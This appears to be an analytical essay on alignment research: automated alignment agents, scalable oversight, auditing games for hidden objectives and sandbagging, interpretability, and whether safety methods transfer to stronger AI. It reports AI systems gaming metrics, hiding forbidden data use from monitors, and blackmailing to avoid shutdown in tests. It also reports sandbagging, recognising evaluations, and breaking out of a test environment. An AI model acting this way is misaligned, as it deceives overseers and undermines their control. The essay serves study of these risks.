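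The agents also cheated in ways the researchers had not predicted. They could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the resulting PGR, so some worked out the correct label by changing a single answer and checking whether the PGR rose. Limiting submissions stopped this only when the limit was extremely strict. On the programming task, agents skipped the teacher and ran the code to see whether it worked. Wen and colleagues used the preference task for their main result because it was the hardest to cheat on, and they conclude that future studies should test the agents' ideas on data the agents have never worked with.

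A study published in August did so. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, set agents to reduce ten faults in small models, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to users who try to get around the safeguards. For each fault, the agents tried to raise several benchmark scores at once. The measure resembles PGR, with a perfect score as the ceiling:

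share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

Chen and colleagues combined the shares of the gap closed on each benchmark with a geometric mean, which multiplies the shares together and takes a root. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third scores zero, although its ordinary average would be 60%. This stops agents from ignoring the hardest benchmark. The agents closed 96% of the gap for reward hacking, 82% for deception and only 26% for sycophancy. For all ten faults, the best method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, and it helped on models up to 4.7 times as large.

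Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, giving each up to eight hours. On average, the agents overtook the best human idea after six hours. The agents revised their ideas many times after seeing results, which the researchers could not do, so the comparison mostly shows the value of easy repetition. The models in the main experiments had at most 14 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading commercial model. In an early trial on a commercial model, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 design further training for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. Training on only about 2,400 examples brought the unfinished model's alignment scores close to those of the released model, though the trial measured only the same ten faults. This is progress on today's faults even if the ten methods do not work on strong AI, but applying it to long-horizon risk requires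 assuming that the benchmarks still detect the fault in a system that understands what they are for.

### Could automated research be persuasive and wrong?

Many people hope that AI agents will eventually do most alignment research, with each generation of agents checking that the next is safe. Four researchers at the UK AI Security Institute think this could go badly wrong even if every agent is honest. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, worry about the moment when somebody has to combine all the research into one estimate of the chance that the next model is scheming, by which they mean secretly pursuing a goal of its own. The argument goes as follows:

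1. Nobody can measure the alignment of a very capable system directly, so the estimate depends on judgements about what indirect tests show.
2. People are systematically bad at some of these judgements, and no answer key exists.
3. Agents trained on human approval will make the mistakes that people fail to notice, because training removes the ones they do notice.
4. In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes. Here the mistake might come to light only after a company had released a dangerous model.

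The problem has been compared to nineteenth-century physics, when most physicists believed that an invisible substance carried light. Experiments eventually proved them wrong, and their mistake caused no deaths in the meantime.

Papers that are each correct can still lead to a badly wrong estimate if they share an assumption. Suppose a safe model always passes each of ten tests, and a scheming model passes each one half the time. If the tests are independent, a scheming model has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing them all. Someone who initially put the probability of scheming at 50% would lower it to about 0.1% after the model passed all ten. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten tests rest on the same mistaken theory and would pass any model, the probability falls only to about 9%. Passing another hundred tests based on the same theory would hardly lower it further.

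Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to make this worse, since copies of one model share their training and therefore their blind spots. Wen and colleagues saw a similar effect when they did not assign each agent its own line of research, and the agents soon converged on a few ideas. Agents also write far more than people can review, and they may make unfamiliar mistakes. For example, an agent could save a secret test as "scheming_test.py", where the model being tested would see it.

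Parts of this objection have good replies. Chen and colleagues answer that their study uses a benchmark to test whether a fix works, so a persuasive agent has nobody to persuade. This holds for faults that a benchmark can measure, but for the final estimate someone still has to judge whether ten good scores mean that a model is safe. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, is more optimistic about experimental work in general, because much of it resembles ordinary science, which people have a fairly good record of judging. Wen and colleagues likewise found that checking the agents' solutions took far less time than coming up with them would have, though they expect this to change if agents are rewarded only for results.

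In Chen and colleagues' study, people and monitoring programs caught agents cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. Some agents used forbidden data and tried to hide this from the program that approved each method. Nobody knows how many cases of cheating were missed, and the argument is about those. Bowkis and colleagues have not measured whether agents' mistakes are harder to spot than people's, so their conclusion is still a prediction.

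Bowkis and colleagues suggest two experiments. In the first, researchers would tell an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers and count how many a review team finds. The second is a form of sandwiching that uses finished research. A team of non-experts and agents would work on a question that specialists answered only after the agents' training data ended. Researchers would then check the team's answer against the known one instead of having experts judge it.

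### How large a gap an overseer can bridge

The plan that Bowkis and colleagues criticise depends on weaker systems repeatedly supervising stronger ones. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels (2025) tried to calculate how often that would succeed. The study treats oversight as a game between an overseer and a more capable opponent, each with an Elo rating, as in chess. A player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to score about 9% of the available points.

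Each player has a general rating and another for the particular game. The game rating stays flat while a model is too weak to play at all, then rises in a straight line with general ability, and flattens out again once the model plays about as well as anyone can. Engels fitted these lines to the results of existing models in four games:

- Mafia, a party game in which players try to work out who among them is secretly an enemy
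- Debate, in which one side defends a wrong answer
- Backdoor Code, in which one model hides a security flaw in a program and another looks for it
- Wargames, based on a simulated conflict.

When the supervised system was 400 points above its overseer in general ability, oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. Engels predicts that these rates will fall further as the supervised systems become stronger.

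The calculation allows for nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. Smaller steps are easier, but more of them are needed, and the chain fails if any step fails. In the made-up example below, the rules of the game favour the overseer by 300 points, and the steps succeed or fail independently.

| Steps | Gap at each step | Chance of success at each step | Chance that every step succeeds |
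|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 points | 36% | 36% |
| 2 | 200 points | 64% | 41% |
| 4 | 100 points | 76% | 33% |

Two steps succeed more often than one, but four succeed less often than either. If the rules gave the overseer no advantage, extra steps would only lower the success rate. Two steps of 200 points each would succeed about 6% of the time, compared with 9% for a single step of 400 points.

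Even the figure for Debate is little better than a coin toss, which would be alarming in a real attempt to keep control of a strong AI. But the games may be harsher than real life, where a company can combine several kinds of oversight and refuse to release a model it has not managed to check. On the other hand, the figures depend on the straight lines continuing beyond the models anyone has tested, and a strong AI that found an entirely new way to win would break the pattern. The most useful results are probably the differences between games. Catching a hidden flaw in code seems to be much harder than judging a debate, so a company that relies on code review should worry more about falling behind its models.

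### Auditing games

An auditing game tests whether teams can find a flaw that another team has deliberately trained into a model. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran the best-known one at Anthropic in 2025 and described it in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They trained a model to seek high scores from the scoring program used in its own training, whether or not its answers were good. They first gave it invented documents describing 52 strange biases of such programs, for example that they score recipes higher if they contain chocolate. They then rewarded the model for exploiting most of these biases. The model went on to exploit the rest too, so it had learned a general goal.

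Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the hidden goal. Those three could inspect the model's internal workings and training data, while the fourth could only chat with it. This is useful to regulators because it suggests that an outside auditor with ordinary customer access might miss a serious fault. But with only four teams, skill or luck could also explain the difference. The teams also knew they were playing a game, so they had good reason to keep looking.

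Auditors did worse in a later, harder game described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), where the flaw was sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test to hide an ability. One team prepared five models, only some of which sandbagged, and tried to make them hard to catch. The auditors could not reliably tell which were which. Retraining a sandbagging model on a single correct demonstration restored its full ability, but the same retraining sometimes improved the other models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. Including models that don't sandbag makes this a better test than the earlier game, because an auditor who flagged every model would never miss a flaw, but the results would be useless.

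New tools have since improved the auditors' chances. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe another model's internal activity in words, and a third to reconstruct that activity from the description. Omitting something important makes the reconstruction worse, so training pushes the descriptions to become more informative. AI agents with this tool were better than agents without it at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without seeing its training data. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool also found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so in its written reasoning.

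All these games assume that a flaw that develops by accident would look much like one researchers planted. They also assume that the model will not try to thwart the auditors, but a strong AI might know that they were reading its internal activity and learn to disguise it.

### The complaint about interpretability

Auditing games matter for interpretability research because they show whether a tool is useful. Much of the field's work has never been tested this way. *Mech Interp is a La Croix of Actual Safety Research*, an essay of October 2026, criticised many interpretability papers for reporting correlations of little practical use. (La Croix is a sparkling water with only a hint of flavour.) For example, a researcher might find a pattern of activity inside a model that usually appears when the model lies. But if most of the lies in the experiment were about money, the pattern might reflect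 money more than lying.

Statistical mistakes make the problem worse. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, recall a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain activity related to the people's emotions. A scan tests thousands of points, and if 50,000 points each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm, about 50 will show activity by chance. Méloux and colleagues report that several popular interpretability methods likewise produce plausible explanations of untrained neural networks, which have learned nothing for the methods to explain.

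The tools have also often performed worse than simpler ones. Attempts to use one popular family of them for tasks such as detecting lies "generally failed to outperform simpler methods", according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026) found that individual neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than an ordinary classifier trained on labelled examples. The same neurons did help an auditor find hidden behaviours in altered models, which makes sense because someone looking for an unknown fault has no labelled examples to train a classifier on.

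Two of the largest teams in the field have partly accepted the criticism. Google DeepMind's team gave up its goal of reverse-engineering whole models and now measures its progress by results on practical safety problems (*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, December 2025). Anthropic's team made a similar change over the following year. The strongest reason to continue the work, given in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. If that continues, a company that can only read what its models write will catch less and less, and even a mediocre way of looking inside them could become valuable.

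Some researchers think the change has gone too far. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that when teams have to beat simple methods on a practical measure, the work that does so survives whether or not it helps anyone understand the model better. It also warns that tools that describe a model's thoughts in words can make them up. Others hope that full understanding is closer than it looked. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence that networks mix unrelated ideas together. In the last layer of one well-known image model, almost no neurons made sense, but after ordinary improvements to the design, 99 to 100% of them did. If language models prove as readable, today's correlations might be a first step toward a much fuller understanding.

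A funder can ask for evidence without settling that argument. If a team says its tool will catch dangerous models, the funder can ask the team to try the tool on an untrained network and to play an auditing game against people who have only ordinary methods. Both tests are feasible now. A team that wants to understand how neural networks work, and promises no safety tool, should not have to win the game, but it would still need to show that its methods don't produce the same explanations for an untrained network, where there is nothing to explain.

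## Whether success with weak AI carries over to strong AI

A tool that wins an auditing game works on the models researchers have now. Whether it will also work on strong AI is a question of transfer, which means that a method that works on one system or in one situation continues to work on a different or more capable one. Engineers rely on transfer all the time. A company that crashes fifty test cars into a wall assumes that the fifty thousand it sells will crumple in the same way, and it is usually right. Some researchers think AI developers cannot assume this. Their argument goes as follows:

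1. Strong AI will differ from weak AI in ways that matter for safety.
2. Methods that researchers have tested only on weak AI therefore rest on an untested theory of those differences.
3. The first serious failure with strong AI may be irreversible.
4. So success with weak AI is poor evidence of safety with strong AI, and nobody should rely on it.

The third premise explains why weak evidence is not enough here, although it might be for a new phone. The premise does not make the evidence any weaker.

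### Before and After

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the best-known version of the argument in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "Before" is the time when no AI system or group of systems is powerful enough to kill everyone or resist correction, and "After" is the time when one is. They argue that developers have to align AI systems Before, but the alignment has to hold After, so developers can never fully test it in the conditions where it has to work.

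Yudkowsky and Soares compare the move from weak AI to strong AI with making a co-worker called Bob the dictator of a country. A cautious country might first make him the mock dictator of a town, to see whether he abuses his power. But the townspeople could still beat Bob up and refuse him the job, so his good behaviour there would be weak evidence of what he would do once he could order the army to intimidate parliament.

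More elaborate tests have the same weakness. Researchers could trick a weak AI into believing it could seize power, and train it not to try. But an AI that falls for fake weapons is different from one that has built real weapons and understands them in detail. Researchers could also study the AI's internal states and try to predict what it would do with a real opportunity. The prediction would depend on a theory of how artificial minds work and how they change as they grow more capable, and the only complete test of that theory is to give an AI the real opportunity. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same objection to having several superintelligent systems police one another, which would also have to work the first time.

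They also imagine aliens who offer Earth great wealth for making a delivery to a distant star, but will destroy Earth if the delivery fails. Scientists who had just discovered Newton's laws would want to accept, because the laws had made so many successful predictions. At the speed at which the Earth circles the Sun, Newton's formula for the energy of a moving object is wrong by less than one part in 100 million. At 90% of the speed of light, the true energy is about three times what the formula gives, and the delivery would fail. The only warnings would have been small anomalies, such as a drift in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century that Newton's laws could not explain.

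The story shows that a well-tested theory can fail in new conditions with little warning, but not how often this happens. Newton's laws had already carried over from falling objects on Earth to moons and planets. A regulator who rejected every extrapolation would have been right to refuse the aliens' offer, but would also have wrongly refused the Moon landings. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers sometimes succeed at the first attempt, as some designers of space probes have, but only with a strong theory of what they are building. AI researchers have no comparable theory, and few would claim to have one.

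The argument also assumes that an AI can tell when its opportunity is real. Weak AI doesn't always recognize this. During the UK institute's July incident, Claude Mythos 5 described its real targets as simulated. A system that cannot tell the difference might behave the same way Before and After, whether that behavior is good or bad. But a strong AI would probably be better at telling real opportunities from simulated ones, so this is only limited reassurance.

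### Karnofsky's four difficulties

In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky described and nicknamed four reasons why a good test result might be misleading. He wished AI safety research were more like car safety research, where a test crash is a good guide to a real one and a missed fault usually leads, at worst, to a handful of accidents and a recall.

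The Lance Armstrong problem is that good behaviour looks the same as well-hidden bad behaviour. Armstrong won the Tour de France seven times in a row while testers caught many of his rivals using banned drugs. More than five years after his last win, investigators concluded that he had used banned drugs throughout his career and had run an unusually sophisticated operation to hide it. If tests catch a model deceiving people less often after new training, the model may have become more honest, or it may have become better at deceiving or at judging when it would get caught.

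Anthropic ran into this problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's existing alignment tests had dropped to 0%, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's interpretability researchers subtracted the pattern of internal activity linked to this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. The correction was only partial, so the true rate could be higher.

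An AI may really behave well while people are in control, but not afterwards. This is the difficulty with Bob. Karnofsky names this problem after Shakespeare's King Lear, who gives his kingdom to the two daughters who flatter him, only for them to show their contempt once they have it. Karnofsky also compares it to Volkswagen's engines, which the company programmed to control their emissions only during laboratory tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times more nitrogen oxides. Regulators could catch Volkswagen by testing its cars on real roads, but nobody should test an AI by giving it a real chance to take over.

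The lab mice problem was that researchers could not study the behaviour they feared because AI systems were not yet capable of it. They were like doctors who could experiment only on mice. Karnofsky expected this to be temporary, and the problem has largely passed. In 2022 he could point to hardly any models that deceived their supervisors, and he wanted researchers to train some on purpose. Researchers have since done so, and Mythos 5 created fake accounts without being trained to. He also worried that by the time such systems existed, companies would be copying them for all kinds of uses and would have little time to learn from them, which describes 2026 fairly well.

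Karnofsky called the last difficulty the first contact problem, because preparing for AI systems far more capable than people is like preparing to meet extraterrestrials. Such systems might coordinate so well that using one to supervise another would be hopeless. They might rearrange their internal workings to mislead anyone inspecting them, or reason with concepts that people could not learn in centuries. He did not think anyone should be confident about whether this will happen.

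Ajeya Cotra combined most of these worries in one analogy. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it, using only interviews and work trials that the child invents. Some applicants want to help, some want to please the child, and some want to steal the company. The child would struggle to tell them apart, and the thieves would have the most reason to do well in the interview.

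### Are the premises true?

Several researchers doubt the first premise because present models have been easier to align than many people expected. In 2019 leading AI scientists were still debating whether a machine could ever be made to understand human values. The most impressive systems of the time learned by trial and error in artificial worlds, as AlphaGo Zero did by playing millions of games against itself. Companies then began training language models on enormous amounts of human writing. The result "understands human values fairly innately now", Adrià Garriga-Alonso told Transformer. If more capable models understand people even better, some parts of alignment may become easier as AI gets stronger.

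Others accept the encouraging results from present models but reject the conclusion. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in the company's alignment methods, called most current models "pretty well aligned". He thought he would probably trust the considered values of one of them, Claude 3 Opus, over those of an average person, but he remained "very worried about alignment in the future". Mythos 5's attack also showed that a model can understand values without acting on them.

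Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope defended a more optimistic view in their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*. They argued that:

- developers can inspect and change every number inside a neural network, which nobody can do with a child or a pet, although people usually manage to raise children and train pets
- if an AI were secretly planning to kill people, training would tend to dismantle the part of the network responsible and use it to improve performance instead
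- human values must be fairly simple, because children learn them within a few years, and an AI that learns morality early will want to stay moral as it becomes more powerful
- each generation of controllable AI can help to control the next, and this might continue indefinitely.

Critics replied that training changes only what affects the score. An AI that had a different goal but knew it had to score well would score well, so training would do little to remove its real goal. They also pointed out that people can read billions of numbers without knowing what they mean. And one weak AI supervising another is little evidence that a weak AI could supervise a strong one. The reply about training seems the most serious, because training would put almost no pressure on a hidden plan that barely lowered performance. But it shows only that a hidden goal could survive training, not that training is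 likely to produce one.

*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) also challenges the first premise. The essay questions whether controlling a mind requires methods too clever for that mind to understand. Its author knows how evolution uses hormones such as oxytocin to make people love their families, and is still happily married. Similarly, a strong AI might understand exactly how its developers gave it its motives and not want to change them.

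The example also supports the other side. Evolution selected people for having as many descendants as possible, but the author has never become a sperm donor and admits to being "only weakly aligned to evolutionary fitness itself". People's motives lasted, but they differ from what evolution selected for. A company could likewise give an AI lasting goals other than the ones it intended, and the AI might be just as content with them.

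The main objection to the second premise is that each new generation of models is a test of whether the old methods carry over, so the theory does not stay untested. Jan Leike argues that developers "can evolve our mitigations and safeguards incrementally with our models". In 2023, when he was at OpenAI, he and Ilya Sutskever wrote that "our current alignment techniques will not scale to superintelligence" (quoted in MIRI's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*). The two views are compatible, because someone can expect every present method to fail eventually and still hope that researchers will replace each one in time.

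A run of successes is weaker evidence about many future steps than about the next one. Suppose a method has carried over to the next generation ten times in a row, and nobody had any idea of its chances beforehand. Laplace's rule of succession gives it an 11 in 12 chance (92%) of carrying over once more, but only an 11 in 21 chance (52%) of carrying over another ten times in a row. Even these figures assume that every step is alike, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that the step from Before to After is different.

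Garriga-Alonso disputes the third premise. He thinks alignment is easier than he expected "because we can fail at it many times and still be OK". In his view, no new model will suddenly gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, because new models need enormous investment and improve slowly during training, and progress so far has been very smooth. If he is right, the first serious failure will be something like the July incident, and developers will be able to learn from it.

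Amodei is less sure that smooth progress will be safe. He expects problems to be especially likely when AI systems become more powerful than people, because they could then do a much wider range of things, including hiding their actions. Transformer reports that he has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. Smooth progress could also be fast, particularly if AI systems do much of the research. If five small steps came within a month, developers might have no time to correct anything between them.

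So gradual progress weakens the argument a good deal when faults show up early. If a model cheats on its tests or attacks strangers, its developers can find out and try again. Gradual progress helps much less with a system that behaves well until it has a real opportunity to misbehave, because that system produces no early failures to learn from. Yudkowsky and Soares worry mostly about these hidden faults, while Garriga-Alonso's optimism rests mostly on experience with faults that show up early.

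### What experiments show about transfer

Researchers cannot test transfer to strong AI, but they can test whether alignment training carries over to situations that the training did not cover. Anthropic had good reason to try this because its Claude 4 models sometimes misbehaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut them down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that the main cause was a gap in the models' safety training, nearly all of which had consisted of conversations with users. This training had been enough for chatbots, but it did not carry over well when the models began to work as agents, using tools and acting on their own. Anthropic noticed the problem in time to change the training.

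Kutasov and colleagues compared several ways of fixing the problem in Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often it misbehaved in three kinds of fictional dilemma, where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. They give the amount of training in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Further training | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
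| Examples of an AI refusing to misbehave in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | about 30 million | 3% |
| More examples with reasons | 85 million | 1% |
| Conversations advising a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The last result is the most interesting because the AI only advised users who faced a dilemma, yet its own conduct improved as much as it did with 28 times as much training on cases like the test. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude rewrite each answer before training to fit Anthropic's constitution, the company's written statement of how Claude should behave. When they left out this step, the model still misbehaved in 19% of the tests.

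The researchers then gave the models separate, broader automated audits. In these audits, training on cases like the test had not reduced misbehaviour, and the model trained to give advice did best overall. Something similar happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained directly on dilemmas like those in the test. Its rate of blackmail fell almost to zero, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have that training. On the blackmail test alone, the two models would have seemed about equally safe.

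Other training that looked nothing like the tests helped too. In one experiment, training on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AI systems behaving well reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The benefit of training on the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Anthropic reported in the same month that teaching models their written specification improved how they generalised from later alignment training.

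This is good evidence that alignment training can carry over to new situations, but much weaker evidence that it carries over to more capable models. Kutasov and colleagues experimented mainly on small and medium-sized Claude models, and they write that they "don't have systematic evidence about how these methods scale". Anthropic had applied the techniques to every model it released from Opus 4.5 onwards, and had seen improvements. It probably also applied them to Mythos 5, but that model still attacked strangers in July.

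Jack Lindsey, who works on Anthropic's interpretability team, gave a gloomier summary in December 2026. Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that the company's efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the earlier study, in which Kutasov and colleagues showed that some training carries over well but the most obvious kind doesn't. Lindsey's remark suggests that seven months later the company still could not reliably achieve training that carries over. Both the remark and the study are about new situations more than greater capability.

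Lindsey does report one change that comes with capability: reading a model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable way to catch misbehaviour. This has happened with Claude Mythos 5.2 and also with GPT-6 Astra, whose written reasoning OpenAI found harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. These are small steps between weak systems, but they support the first premise, because the models have changed in a way that makes a safety method less reliable.

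The evidence on whether methods carry over to larger models is mixed. The fixes that Chen and colleagues tested also worked on somewhat larger models, but the one idea that Wen and colleagues tried on a production model made no measurable difference. In both studies, as in the weak-to-strong experiments, researchers could check whether the method had worked. Nobody will be able to check this reliably with strong AI.

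### If nothing transferred, nobody could show progress

The argument against transfer creates a problem for anyone who wants to fund alignment research. If success with weak AI provided no evidence about strong AI, no present experiment could show that any method reduces long-horizon risk, whether pessimists or AI companies favor it. Funders could not fairly demand evidence of progress, because nobody could supply it, and they would have no way to tell a brilliant project from a useless one.

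Yudkowsky and Soares can accept this because they want governments to stop companies from pushing AI further, rather than more money for the same race. A ban does not depend on any alignment method carrying over to strong AI. Pessimists who still ask for research grants will find it harder to accept. If nothing transferred, Richard Ngo's charge that safety research is a "fake field" would be fair, but it would apply equally to any alternative that researchers could test only on weak AI.

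The argument also limits what pessimists can say about failures, because failures of weak AI are evidence about strong AI only if something carries over from one to the other. MIRI's memo, for example, lists misbehaviour by present models as "clear early indicators" that AI is very difficult to control. In one case, xAI told its chatbot Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could support them well, and Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler". In another, OpenAI's model o1 was being tested on breaking into a computer, but the computer had failed to start. The model found a way into the software running the whole test and used it to get the answer.

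MIRI could reply that failures are more informative than successes, just as a bicycle can show that a bridge is too weak for a lorry but not that it is strong enough. That is reasonable, but success is still some evidence. Suppose that methods that would work on strong AI have a 10% chance of failing badly in tests on weak AI, and methods that would not work have a 40% chance. A bad failure is then four times as likely if the methods would not work, and finding none is 1.5 times as likely if they would work (90% divided by 60%). Anyone who would worry more after seeing a failure has to worry at least a little less after looking hard and finding none.

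A more useful question is therefore what carries over and how much. Some methods may not carry over at all. A company could stop a weak model from explaining how to make a bomb by removing everything about explosives from its training data. But a strong AI that could do original chemistry might work this out for itself, and the method would then fail on the models where it matters most.

Other methods may carry over partly. If a monitor catches 90% of planted attacks by one model, 80% by the next and 70% by the one after, it is getting worse, but it still reduces the risk, and researchers know roughly how fast it is failing. They can learn this only by testing the same method on successive generations of models. Companies usually improve their methods with each new model, which is sensible but hides how well the old methods would have worked. Keeping one old version for comparison would take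 little effort. The trend could still change when strong AI arrives, so it is better evidence that the method will be inadequate by a certain point than that it will be safe to rely on until then.

Researchers may also learn something that remains useful after a method stops working. A safety valve from a steam engine would be useless on a nuclear reactor, but reactor designers still rely on the thermodynamics that scientists worked out partly by studying steam engines. Similarly, the 3 million tokens of advice that improved Claude Sonnet 4 may do nothing for a model built in 2028, but the finding that explanations carry over better than bare examples might still hold, and might help developers decide what to try.

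Joe Carlsmith's plan in *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025) depends on this kind of understanding. He calls a situation a "dangerous input" if an AI could successfully go rogue in it. Developers would first make sure that an AI follows instructions in safe situations, where it could not successfully go rogue, and that it is not faking. They would then study how its behaviour carries over between safe situations until they could predict what it would do in a dangerous one. Yudkowsky and Soares would rightly say that this last prediction still rests on a theory that has not been tested in dangerous situations. But a theory that had correctly predicted the behaviour of five new models in advance would deserve more trust than one that had never been tested at all. If researchers kept getting such predictions wrong, that would be evidence against relying on any method, however well it scored.

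### Whether alignment methods would fail together

*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* compares the effort spent on AI safety so far with the effort spent on two older projects. Its rough estimates, which come partly from asking chatbots, are 15,000 to 30,000 person-years for steam engine safety, about 3.5 million for the Moon landings and the rocketry behind them, and 3,600 to 27,000 for AI safety so far. The author guesses that the field is 10 to 20% done. That guess only makes sense if much of the work carries over to strong AI. The author argues that anyone who disagrees must think that most present research will not help with strong AI, and that the solution needs a breakthrough very few people are working on.

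The author thinks it unlikely that making strong AI safe will depend on a single discovery, because safety work in other fields rarely does. Aircraft, for example, are safe because engineers added one precaution after another. If several methods each partly carry over from weak AI to strong AI, a company might get enough protection by combining them.

Combining several methods works only if they fail for different reasons. Dung and Mai (2025) give an example in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. If ten methods each failed 10% of the time and their failures were independent, all ten would fail together only once in 10 billion cases. If they always failed together, the chance of disaster would still be 10%, as with a single method. The real figure is probably in between, because methods can share a weakness, just as tests can rely on the same mistaken theory.

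Dung and Mai examined seven alignment methods and seven conditions that might make them fail. The table gives their ratings for the three conditions most relevant to whether success carries over to strong AI.

| Method | Very high or suddenly rising capability | Deception that begins early in training | Dangerous generalisation from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers | May fail | May fail | May fail |
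| AI feedback, in which another model rates them using written rules | May fail | May fail | May fail |
| Weak-to-strong training | May fail | May fail | May fail |
| Debate between two AI systems before a human judge | May fail | Holds | May fail |
| Representation engineering, which alters internal patterns linked to ideas such as honesty | Holds | May fail | May fail |
| Scientist AI, which would explain and predict but pursue no goals | Unclear | Holds | Holds |
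| Iterated amplification, in which a person splits up tasks for AI systems and trains a better system on the results | Holds | Holds | May fail |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are cheap and fit easily into how companies already build models. But they share almost all their weaknesses, so a company that used all three would be much less protected than it seemed. Scientist AI and iterated amplification do better, but both would probably produce less capable systems, which companies have strong reasons not to accept. The ratings also slightly overstate how well these two do. Dung and Mai warn in their discussion that iterated amplification may be prone to deception, and that a very capable Scientist AI might start to pursue goals, or cause great harm even without goals.

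Dung and Mai suggest combining debate with representation engineering, because each works in most of the conditions where the other fails. But both, like every other method in the table except Scientist AI, may fail if AI systems generalise from their training in dangerous ways. For example, a model might learn to be honest only in situations like those in its training. Yudkowsky and Soares worry about this possibility, and adding more methods with the same weakness would not remove it.

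These ratings are judgements, and Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. Researchers could check some of the ratings now by planting the same fault in several generations of models, applying two methods to each, and counting how often both fail on the same model. If each method failed 10% of the time and both failed in 1% of cases, their failures would look independent. If both failed in 8% of cases, the second method would add very little, and a funder would do better to pay for a less reliable method that fails for different reasons.

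## The objection that safety work ignores existing harms

A funder could be sure that a method would carry over to strong AI and still be wrong to pay for it, if the money would do more good for people whom AI systems already harm. Critics often make this objection by calling AI safety research a distraction, a word that covers four separate claims:

- Talk of future risk reduces attention to existing harms. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", as quoted in Price's *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023).
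- Research on future risk takes money and talent from work on existing harms. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, writes in *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist*, an extract from her 2023 book, that putting hypothetical harms first "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention".
- Fear of extinction serves AI companies. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, accuse company laboratories of publishing reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios".
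- People harmed now have a stronger claim to help. Margaret Mitchell, who used to oversee ethical AI research at Google, called ignoring active harms "a privilege that some of us don't have" in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

Timnit Gebru has made some version of all four. She co-led Google's ethical AI team until 2020, when she refused to take her name off a paper about the dangers of large language models. According to TIME, she says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute cited that paper in an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms, such as the exploitation of workers and the flood of synthetic media.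 But they agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks for AI-generated material.

### The distraction argument step by step

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, tried to state the distraction argument precisely enough to test it. By existential risk they mean mainly the risk of human extinction. Their version goes as follows:

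1. Talk of existential risk has four effects. It increases hype and investment, it lets technology executives dominate debates about AI policy while they argue for regulating themselves, it lets companies steer public discussion towards the future, and it leads politicians to write laws about future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harms that AI causes today.
3. So it does distract from them.

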